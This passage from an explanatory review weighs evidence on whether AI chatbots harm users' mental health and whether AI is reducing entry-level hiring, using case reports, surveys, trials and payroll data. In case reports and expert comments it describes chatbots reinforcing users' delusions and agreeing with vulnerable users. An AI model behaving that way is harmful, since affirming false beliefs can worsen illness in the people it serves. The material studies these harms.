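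In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the rise was gradual, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Sharma and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause.

The mix of people who gave ratings may have changed. Suppose 300 of every 10,000 ratings concern a worrying conversation and 4,000 concern software. If Claude gets better at programming and users submit 2,000 fewer complaints about faulty code, the worrying share rises from 3 to 3.75 percent even though those conversations haven't changed. Software's share of the ratings did fall. But distortion also became more common within the high-risk subjects, such as relationships and mental health, so a change in the mix of subjects can't be the whole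 explanation. Signs of vulnerability also increased, perhaps because more vulnerable people began using Claude or rating its responses, or because users became more willing to confide in it.

A holdout group could have separated these possibilities. If Anthropic had kept a few percent of users, chosen at random, on the older models after May 2025, changes in the users would have affected both groups, and any difference between the groups would have been due to the new models. Without a holdout group, the researchers had only a before-and-after comparison.

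For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues did not follow people from one conversation to the next, so even with a holdout group they could not have seen dependence build up over months, or a false belief fade after a talk with a friend. They had no information about users' later health, finances or relationships. They also had no data on people who did not use a chatbot. Without Claude, some of the people who asked it to confirm that they were being followed would have found agreement on an internet forum, and others might have dropped the idea.

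Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that other companies could repeat the analysis on their own chatbots. Outsiders can't repeat it on Claude because Anthropic holds the conversations. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, which is why the study of trends had to rely on rated ones. Tamkin and colleagues note that competition discourages AI companies from publishing usage data. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for releasing unflattering figures, but each chose the definitions, period and results to publish about its own product, and outside access to the underlying data remains a separate problem.

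## Linking chatbot use to mental health outcomes, 2025 to 2026

An alarming chatbot conversation is not a reliable sign of illness, and people can also become ill without having one. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, note that two users may write much the same words in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Someone who talks to a chatbot until four every morning may be harmed by the lost sleep alone, even if no message would worry a reviewer. Estimates drawn from conversations, such as OpenAI's, therefore don't show how many people became ill, and researchers have to study the users as well as the text to find out.

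### Cases and clinical notes

The most detailed evidence concerns single patients. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a British emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents took away her phone, they found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The order of events is consistent with the chatbot causing her symptoms, but she also had a fever and bouts of confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain. A week without sleep can also help bring on mania. In another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians regarded the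 chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

Larger collections have the weaknesses of spontaneous reporting. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of harm, 95 from users and 90 from partners, relatives and others who knew them. About a third of the accounts mentioned earlier mental illness, and 45 percent described a suspected first episode of a new illness. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published cases, includes 36 taken from the media, in which adolescents had a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes. Adolescents may be more vulnerable, or journalists may be more likely to report what happens to them.

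If 3 people in 10,000 develop a first psychosis each year, 100 million chatbot users would have 30,000 such episodes a year even if chatbots were harmless. Many of those patients would have talked to a chatbot in the weeks before, some of them about their delusions. A few hundred accounts can establish that chatbots sometimes encourage a delusion, but not whether the yearly total was 30,000 or 33,000.

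Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, has received many messages since 2023 from chatbot users and especially their relatives, according to the university's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. His group then looked for cases of possible harm in clinical notes, and published the results as *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*. They searched 10.7 million notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025, using the terms "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. Two of the researchers read the 181 matching notes, which covered 126 patients, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating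 disorders (5). Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their illness or for company.

The 38 cases among 53,974 patients amount to about 7 in 10,000. But staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so a case appears only if the patient mentioned one and somebody wrote it down. The number of patients who used chatbots is also unknown. If half of them did, the recorded rate of possible harm was 14 in 10,000 users, and if only one in twenty did, it was 141. Notes about chatbots became more frequent over the period, and in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes this partly to greater awareness among staff. He calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, and he is probably right that the search missed many. But his group could not tell how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot, and someone who believes that ChatGPT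 is sending him secret messages might have had the same delusion about his television thirty years ago.

### Distressed people choose chatbots

Surveys at least include people who do not use AI. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 Americans in the spring of 2025, about 10 percent of whom used AI every day. After adjustment for age, income, education and similar characteristics, daily use was associated with 29 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. HealthDay's *Spending A Lot Of Time With AI Chatbots?* (2026) reported this as a 30 percent higher risk, which is too high because an odds ratio overstates the increase in risk when an outcome is common. About 26 percent of people who used AI less than daily had such symptoms. Raising those odds by 29 percent gives a risk of about 31 percent, which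 is about 20 percent higher.

The detailed results do not point clearly to a harmful effect. People who used AI several times a day had no more symptoms than people who used it once a day. Personal use was associated with depression, but use for work or school was not. The association was clear among people aged 25 to 64 but not among 18- to 24-year-olds, the group that most of the public worry is about. Perlis and colleagues say that their results are equally consistent with AI use causing depression and with depression causing AI use.

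Other surveys suggest that a single question about frequency misses too much. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* surveyed 952 people. Those who had tried generative AI and those who never had scored almost the same on a measure of distress from psychosis-like experiences (13.9 and 13.1), but people who used it several times a day averaged 21.8, against 12.7 for less frequent users. This could be because only heavy use does harm, or because unwell people use AI more heavily. In *Beyond Frequency*, how often the Chinese students used AI had no overall association with their depressive symptoms. Students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for company had slightly more.

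The problem is worst when a survey asks about use for mental health, because distress is why people use the chatbot. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. Those who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health in the past month were 2.2 times as likely to have significant symptoms of depression. Drug researchers call this problem *confounding by indication*. For example, people who take antidepressants are more depressed than people who don't, but that alone doesn't show that the pills cause depression.

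The table uses an invented population to show how strong the effect can be. Of a million young people, 100,000 are depressed. Of these, 30 percent consult a chatbot, compared with 15 percent of everyone else. In the first row, the chatbot has no effect on anyone. In the second, it cures a third of the depressed people who consult it.

| Effect of the chatbot | Depressed among 165,000 users | Depressed among 835,000 non-users | Apparent relative risk |
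|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 (18.2%) | 70,000 (8.4%) | 2.2 |
| Cures a third of depressed users | 20,000 (12.1%) | 70,000 (8.4%) | 1.4 |

A chatbot with no effect produces the same ratio as the real survey, and one that cured 10,000 people still looks harmful. Bias can also hide a real harm if an analysis ignores income. Daily users in the survey by Perlis and colleagues were richer and better educated than other people, and such people tend to have less depression regardless of chatbot use.

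This selection is likely to matter more as more young people ask chatbots for mental health advice. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reported a first national survey, which several of the same researchers repeated a year later. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that the share who had asked for such advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five. RAND puts the increase at more than 40 percent, while Harvard Gazette's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* puts it at 60 percent. Rounding could explain the difference, since 13 and 19 percent also round to one in eight and one in five, but a rise from 13 to 19 percent is an increase of 46 percent.

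The second survey had 1,727 participants, aged 12 to 21. More than 90 percent of those who had asked for advice found it useful, and most had told no adult about it. Hao Yu, who led the survey, says it is still an open question whether the advice is useful. He points out that only half of the people who need mental health treatment get any. A teenager on a long waiting list may have no help other than a chatbot, and a study that counted only the young people harmed by chatbots would miss any who were helped.

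### Giving people a chatbot, and taking it away

Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early randomized trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For four weeks, 981 people used versions of ChatGPT that differed in whether they used text or voice and in whether the conversations were personal. No version was clearly better for participants. The finding that attracted the most attention was that the heaviest users were lonelier at the end, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so on this point the trial is no stronger than a survey. The trial also could not show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because all of them used one.

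In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the dose more precisely. They made an open model warmer or colder by adding a fixed quantity to its internal calculations, creating five versions that ranged from seeking friendship to avoiding it. They then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. People who got the friendlier versions became more attached. Their sadness when conversations ended and their wish for future AI companionship were each 6 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early sign of dependence.

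The friendlier versions had no discernible effect on health. The difference in emotional health, an index of depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). That interval is narrow for a trial, but it includes effects that could matter across a population. If 10 percent of people are above a cut-off for depression and everybody's mood gets worse by 0.05 standard deviations, the share rises to about 10.9 percent, or 9,000 more people per million. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse than people assigned to politics. A comparison with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than did harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to those two groups.

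In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach. They studied 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, paying a random half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the others to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people face to face. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. If the effect on loneliness is real and is the same for everyone, the share of people above a cut-off for severe loneliness would fall from, say, 10 percent to 8.4 percent. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from the AI.

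This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use of AI assistants affects people's social lives, but it is fragile. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times as large as the one they found, and the p-value of 0.03 leaves a fair chance that the result was a fluke. Participants also knew what they had given up, which could have influenced their answers. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks later (0.16 standard deviations), although the usage records that participants shared no longer showed a significant difference in ChatGPT use. Perhaps the two-week group had kept up their new social habits, or perhaps they had come to believe that going without AI was good for them. Their mood did not improve,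 which counts somewhat against the second explanation, because people who report what they expect would probably have reported feeling happier too.

Trials of chatbots designed to support people have had more favourable results. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which symptoms fell more among people using a purpose-built therapy chatbot than among people on a waiting list. Because the comparison group received no treatment, the trial cannot show whether the chatbot is as good as a therapist. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app and found no effect on depression, anxiety or anger, though the app seemed to increase positive feelings. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no difference in loneliness between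 people who used a companion chatbot for three weeks and people who played word games instead.

None of these trials lasted long enough to resemble years of use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for about a year. It concluded that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Of the 1,182 people who took the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the missing 63 percent, but it depends on assumptions about the people who dropped out. Participants also chose their own level of use, as in the surveys discussed earlier.

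### Exposed without using it

Every comparison so far treats people who don't use chatbots as unexposed. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, by Harsh Parikh and colleagues (April 2026), argues that this is a mistake and borrows a distinction from air pollution research. *Personal exposure* is a person's own deliberate use of AI. *Ambient exposure* comes from the algorithms around a person, whether or not she uses AI herself. For example, an insurer may use software to assess her claim, and a recommendation algorithm selects what she reads. Ambient exposure also includes other people's chatbot use. If her closest friend starts confiding in a chatbot, she may hear from that friend less often.

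Suppose some outcome affects 10 in 10,000 people in a world without AI. Ambient exposure adds 1 case per 10,000 for everybody, and personal use adds another 2. A researcher comparing 10,000 users with 10,000 non-users would find 13 cases and 11 cases, and would report 2 extra cases among users. The true effect on users is 3 extra cases, because the non-user baseline already includes 1 case caused by AI. This problem is called interference, and it also arises with social media. A trial that assigns individuals to use AI or not would miss the ambient effect too. Parikh and colleagues recommend comparing whole places or periods to study ambient exposure, and following individuals to study personal exposure. They also liken studying AI using a company's usage data to studying smoking using data only from people who buy cigarettes. National surveys include non-users, but Perlis and colleagues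 questioned people only once, so their data cannot show whether AI use came before the depression.

A second difficulty is that the exposure keeps changing, because a company may replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year. In a twelve-month study, for example, users might spend four months with a version that raises a risk by 30 percent and eight months with one that lowers it by 5 percent. The average is a rise of about 7 percent, which describes neither version, and both may have been withdrawn by the time the study is published. Even a single version responds differently to each user. It may reinforce one person's suspicions and ease another's, depending on how each of them writes, so "an hour a day with ChatGPT" is a much less definite dose than 25 milligrams of rofecoxib. Kirk and colleagues avoided the changes by running their own copy of a fixed model, but it was much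 smaller than the leading commercial systems.

Parikh and colleagues outline an example of a proper study of chatbots and depression. It would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds with no previous diagnosis of depression and follow them for 12 months, measuring their chatbot use with questionnaires and records from their phones. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, defined as a diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire for adolescents. The researchers would adjust for mental health at the start, family income and education, social media use, and relationships with other teenagers.

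Leaving out teenagers who already have a diagnosis removes only some of the reverse causation, because an undiagnosed girl may start using a chatbot as her mood begins to fall. Use and mood can also affect each other over time. For example, heavy use in March might make her see less of her friends, the loneliness might lead her to use the chatbot more in June, and she might be depressed by September. Ignoring the loneliness would overlook a reason for her use in June, but adjusting for it in the ordinary way would remove from the estimate part of the harm caused by her use in March.

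Parikh and colleagues recommend methods designed for this situation, such as *marginal structural models*. At each stage, the analyst estimates how likely each teenager was to use the chatbot as much as she did, given her history, and weights her by the inverse of that probability. A teenager with a 25 percent chance of her actual level of use counts four times. In the weighted group, use no longer depends on earlier loneliness, so the analyst does not have to hold loneliness constant. But the method adjusts only for influences the study recorded, and teenagers' reasons for using a chatbot are hard to record.

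### Changes that users did not choose

Natural experiments could help with the unrecorded influences. Parikh and colleagues suggest using times when a government introduces a rule or a company changes its safety filters, because these events change many people's exposure at once, regardless of their mood.

In the simplest case, a researcher could compare calls to crisis lines during a popular chatbot's outage with calls in the same hours of other weeks. But an outage of a few hours would show the effect of suddenly losing the chatbot more than the effect of using it. Kirk and colleagues mention reports that some users become distressed when an outage or an update cuts them off from an AI companion. A rise in calls could mean that the chatbot had been helping its users, or that they had become dependent on it.

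Age limits on chatbots could provide a lasting way to study their effects on mental health. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. People a few months below such a limit are much like people a few months above it, so a difference in their mental health could reveal an effect. But many 17-year-olds will lie about their age or switch to another chatbot, and turning 18 brings other changes, such as in school and work. Withdrawing a model is less informative if it happens everywhere at once, because no similar users keep the model for comparison. This is roughly what happened when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in ChatGPT.

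A staggered release is the most promising way to link chatbot use to mental health outcomes, since researchers could apply the difference-in-differences method they used to study Facebook's arrival at American colleges. If a company released a new companion feature in some regions in January and in others in July, researchers could use the later regions to estimate what would have happened in the earlier ones over those six months without the feature. Choosing the order at random would be better still, because the company might otherwise start where customers are richer or younger.

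Published studies of mental health have made little use of such events so far. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used difference-in-differences to compare social media users who had started using AI companions with two comparison groups, and found no sign that the groups' trends had diverged beforehand. But parallel trends in earlier months cannot rule out bias from people choosing when to start. A woman who starts using a companion the week after her husband's death, for example, would have diverged from the comparison groups anyway.

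### Detecting a 10 percent rise

Serious outcomes such as psychosis and suicide attempts are rare, so even an ideal study would have to be very large. Let p₀ be the yearly risk without the chatbot and p₁ the risk with it. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a study that compares two equal groups needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

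people in each group. If p₁ is 10 percent higher than p₀, the formula gives these figures:

| Yearly risk without the chatbot | Yearly risk with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 15,000 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 160,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.6 million |
| 0.03% | 0.033% | 5.5 million |

The study needs about 1,600 cases in the unexposed group almost regardless of how rare the outcome is, so rarer outcomes require more participants. If the risk in the first row is about right for new depression in teenagers, the study that Parikh and colleagues propose would need about 30,000 participants, which is expensive but possible. The risk in the last row is close to the one assumed earlier for a first psychosis. The Central Denmark Region has about 1.4 million inhabitants, so even a complete register of its population would be too small to answer the question in a year.

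These numbers assume that everybody in one group uses a chatbot and nobody in the other does. If a fifth of each group does the opposite, the difference between the groups shrinks to 60 percent, and the number of people needed rises by a factor of 2.8, from 1.6 to 4.6 million in the third row. Groups of that size exist only in national health records and the companies' user data. At that scale, a slight difference in previous illness between users and non-users would be enough to produce a false rise of 10 percent.

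### Act now, or wait for an effect?

Østergaard thinks the evidence is already good enough to act on. He told Aarhus University that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and that governments should stop letting companies decide whether their own products are safe enough. He reasons partly that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is dangerous for someone who is developing a delusion. He also points out that governments are only now starting to regulate social media, about twenty years after it spread around the world. RAND's commentary likewise calls for rules to protect teenagers. If regulators waited for a study of 11 million people, a real harm could continue for years.

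A sceptic can answer that nobody has yet established an effect on the population's mental health. The surveys cannot separate the effects of chatbots from differences in who uses them. The largest trial found no discernible change in emotional health from friendlier chatbots, and the one trial that took assistants away found a small change in loneliness and none in mood. Therapy chatbots have reduced symptoms, so strict limits could take help away from people who have no other source of it, including some of the 32 Danish patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively.

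The two sides are mostly talking about different people. At a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000, a four-week trial of 2,028 ordinary adults would have an average of 0.05 cases of first psychosis, or 0.5 if chatbots multiplied the risk by ten. The trial would most likely record none either way, so its results don't show that chatbots are safe for someone with schizophrenia. Similarly, 38 worrying files from a psychiatric service are not evidence that the average user is getting worse. Warning patients with psychosis or mania takes little effort and seems justified now, but the claim that chatbots have made whole populations more depressed goes well beyond the evidence.

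Morrin and colleagues, who include Østergaard, propose a register to learn more about the patients most at risk. Clinicians would report suspected episodes, patients could choose to donate their transcripts, and researchers would link both to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. The register would describe the cases much better than newspapers do. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many similar patients used a chatbot and stayed well.

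## Entry-level jobs and the attribution of a labour-market change, 2025 to 2026

A graduate looking for work may have only ambient exposure to AI, through employers who want fewer beginners because software now does part of the work beginners used to do. She cannot see whether this is happening. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes Irene Chang, an engineering graduate who sent about 450 applications, had about 19 interviews and received no offers. She thinks AI may be part of the reason. But good applicants also failed to find work before ChatGPT existed, and if an algorithm did reject her CV, a human recruiter might have rejected it too.

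An unfilled vacancy is no more informative, because employers leave posts empty for many reasons. Suppose a bank that would have hired 100 junior analysts hires 81. Thousands of people applied, and none of those rejected can show that they would have got one of the 19 lost jobs. Payroll records from many firms can at least show whether such jobs are becoming scarcer, and for whom.

### Down 11 percent, up 10 percent

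The best-known study of such records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). The three Stanford economists released a first version in August 2025 and a major revision a year later. They used data from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. They followed a fixed set of these firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and used job titles to assign each worker to an occupation.

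They then ranked the occupations by an *exposure score*, an estimate of how much of a job's work an LLM could speed up. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who devised the main score, had GPT-4 rate the tasks in each occupation. A task counts as 1 if an LLM alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, as ½ if doing so would require extra software built around the LLM, and otherwise as 0. An occupation's score is roughly the average over its tasks. A job with 20 tasks, of which 8 count as 1 and 6 as ½, scores (8 + 3)/20, or 0.55. Software developers and customer service agents score high.

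Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent. This is evidence against explanations such as a collapse in demand for software, which should have hurt older programmers too. Young workers fell behind mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so few of the people affected can point to a job they lost.

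The first version of the study reported a 13 percent decline, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised this to 16 percent in November. Those figures came from a different calculation, which compared jobs within the same firm to remove shocks that hit the whole firm:

ln E[N_fqt] = α_ft + β_fq + γ_qt.

N is the number of young workers in exposure group q at firm f in month t. The term α absorbs anything that changes all of the firm's young employment in the same proportion, β absorbs the firm's usual mix of jobs, and γ is the remaining change associated with exposure. Suppose a firm loses a big customer and goes from 50 to 40 young workers in less exposed jobs and from 50 to 36 in more exposed ones. The less exposed group shrinks to 0.80 of its former size and the more exposed group to 0.72. The relative decline is therefore 10 percent (0.72/0.80 = 0.90), and α absorbs the 20 percent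 cut common to both groups.

Using the simpler measure at both dates, the gap rose from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that after improvements to their data, the within-firm estimates still point the same way but depend more on how the analyst sets up the calculation. They describe all their results as descriptive patterns and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

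### Interest rates, pandemic hiring, taxes and degrees

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from hiring. Iscenko and Millet (2026) are among the critics who consider the attribution to AI flawed, and they offer interest rates as one alternative explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by controlling for an existing measure of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. Employment of young workers in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth without this control, and by 17.8 with it. The jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The measure relies on data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it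 may understate how much higher rates hurt office work. Still, the employment gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

A general hiring slowdown could also produce the gap because some occupations rely more than others on new hires to replace workers who leave the age group. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 people aged 22 to 25, and 25 of them turn 26 each year. The first recruits all 25 replacements from new graduates. The second requires no degree, so 15 of its replacements are 21-year-olds already working there who turn 22, and it hires only 10. If every employer cuts hiring by a fifth, the first group loses five workers and the second loses two. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) mentions a similar argument that some estimates reflect slow hiring in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in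 jobs that do not require a degree, which counts against this explanation.

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the fall. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment well below its old level, where a simple correction should have stopped. But the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. It averaged about 5 points a year both before and after, so the two groups of jobs were already diverging, which violates the parallel-trends assumption of a difference-in-differences comparison. A longer-running problem for young office workers, briefly hidden by the boom, would also fit these figures.

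A 2022 tax change stopped American companies from deducting the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they incurred it. If this were the main cause, the gap should largely disappear outside technology. Removing computer occupations left the estimate essentially unchanged, and removing technology firms reduced it only slightly. Congress restored the deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but the gap kept widening.

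Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point decline halved to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of 3. If pandemic schooling left recent graduates less well prepared, education is a confounder and the smaller figures are nearer the truth. But if AI replaces the textbook knowledge that degrees provide, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

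### Remote work

A beginner who works from home is harder to supervise and learns less from colleagues, so firms with remote staff may prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have mistaken this effect of remote work for an effect of AI. They used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Occupations with high AI exposure are mostly ones that people can do from home, and the rank correlation between AI exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.77.

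When Lambert and Schindler examined the AI and remote-work measures separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either one was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The remote-work measure and the AI score are correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a simple regression, a correlation r between them multiplies the standard error of each estimate by 1/√(1 − r²), which is about 1.6 when r is 0.77. Hundreds of millions of records don't remove the problem, because the scores differ only between occupations, which number only in the hundreds. The regression also tends to attribute the effects of the less accurately measured influence to the more accurately measured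 one. The remote-work measure records what employers offered in their job advertisements, whereas the AI score is a judgement about what the technology could do. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI score and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain their result. Systematic errors, such as AI scores that are too high for jobs where employers distrust the technology, could have a different effect.

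They also compared firms and regions whose mix of occupations made them similarly likely to adopt remote work or AI. Those that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors between 2023 and 2025. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming stresses that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Temple University (2026) reports that a study by Joshua Mask also points to remote work and finds no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations.

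In the ADP data, however, adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's own remote-work measure reduced the decline only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Young people also fared worse in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires. The two teams used different sources (payrolls or online profiles) and defined "junior" differently (by age or by the seniority of the role). Remote work probably accounts for some of the decline, but how much is unclear. Remote work and AI may also act together, since there is evidence that firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt AI.

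### No spike among graduates

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the harm in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They examined June, July and August 2026, reasoning that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be detectable. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but fell outside the official definition of unemployment made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people in an occupation could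 work remotely.

This need not contradict the payroll study, because the two measure different outcomes. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a restaurant counts as employed in the survey, while the payroll data show one fewer young programmer. Surveys also miss modest changes. If a survey reached 1,500 recent graduates each summer and 6 percent were unemployed, the rate would have to change by about 1.7 percentage points to be statistically significant. AI may also affect the comparison groups. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not to blame because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. But a graduate who takes the restaurant job may displace someone without a degree, which is another case of interference.

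ADP's customers include few very small firms, and the sample has a high share of AI-exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the survey, where it could have been due to chance. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. They diverged in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in the most exposed jobs did worse in the ADP data and much better in the survey. Part of the discrepancy may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, but applying the 19 percent figure to the whole country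 would still be unsafe.

### What AI could do and what firms use it for

An exposure score does not measure whether employers have adopted AI, and it leaves out cost, regulation and customers who insist on speaking to a person. According to Employ America, only 3.7 percent of firms in a government survey reported using AI in September 2023, when the gap among young workers had already begun to open. Such low use makes AI an unlikely explanation for much of the early decline, although some employees were doubtless using chatbots without telling anyone, and some firms may have stopped recruiting in anticipation of AI. 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* reports that in February 2026 the Stanford team acknowledged that meaningful effects might have begun as late as 2024.

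Anthropic's data on how people use Claude provide more direct evidence. They cover which tasks people bring to Claude and whether they hand the task over or work on it with Claude's help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed both kinds of use together. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with a fall of about 10 percent in young workers' employment, and the association weakened steadily with age. Collaborative use had no such association. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is the best evidence in the study for an effect of AI. But the data cover Claude's users, who may not work for the firms in the payroll sample, and ADP had removed the firms' identities, so nobody could check which of them had adopted AI.

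Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms for *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asking them to imagine a lasting need for extra staff in work randomly described as either standardised or requiring judgement. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the work required judgement. They also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. Because the descriptions were randomly assigned, the first result is sound evidence that the type of work affected managers' answers, though they may act differently when they have a real post to fill.

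### Why the gap does not count lost jobs

Even if AI caused the entire 19 percent gap, the number of jobs it eliminated would depend on how employment in both groups of occupations would have changed without it. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The last two columns show two possible scenarios without AI.

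| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Without AI, if both groups had grown 10% | Without AI, if both had shrunk 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 57 | 50.7 | 62.7 | 55.9 |
| Less exposed jobs | 43 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| Total | 100 | 98.0 | 110.0 | 98.0 |

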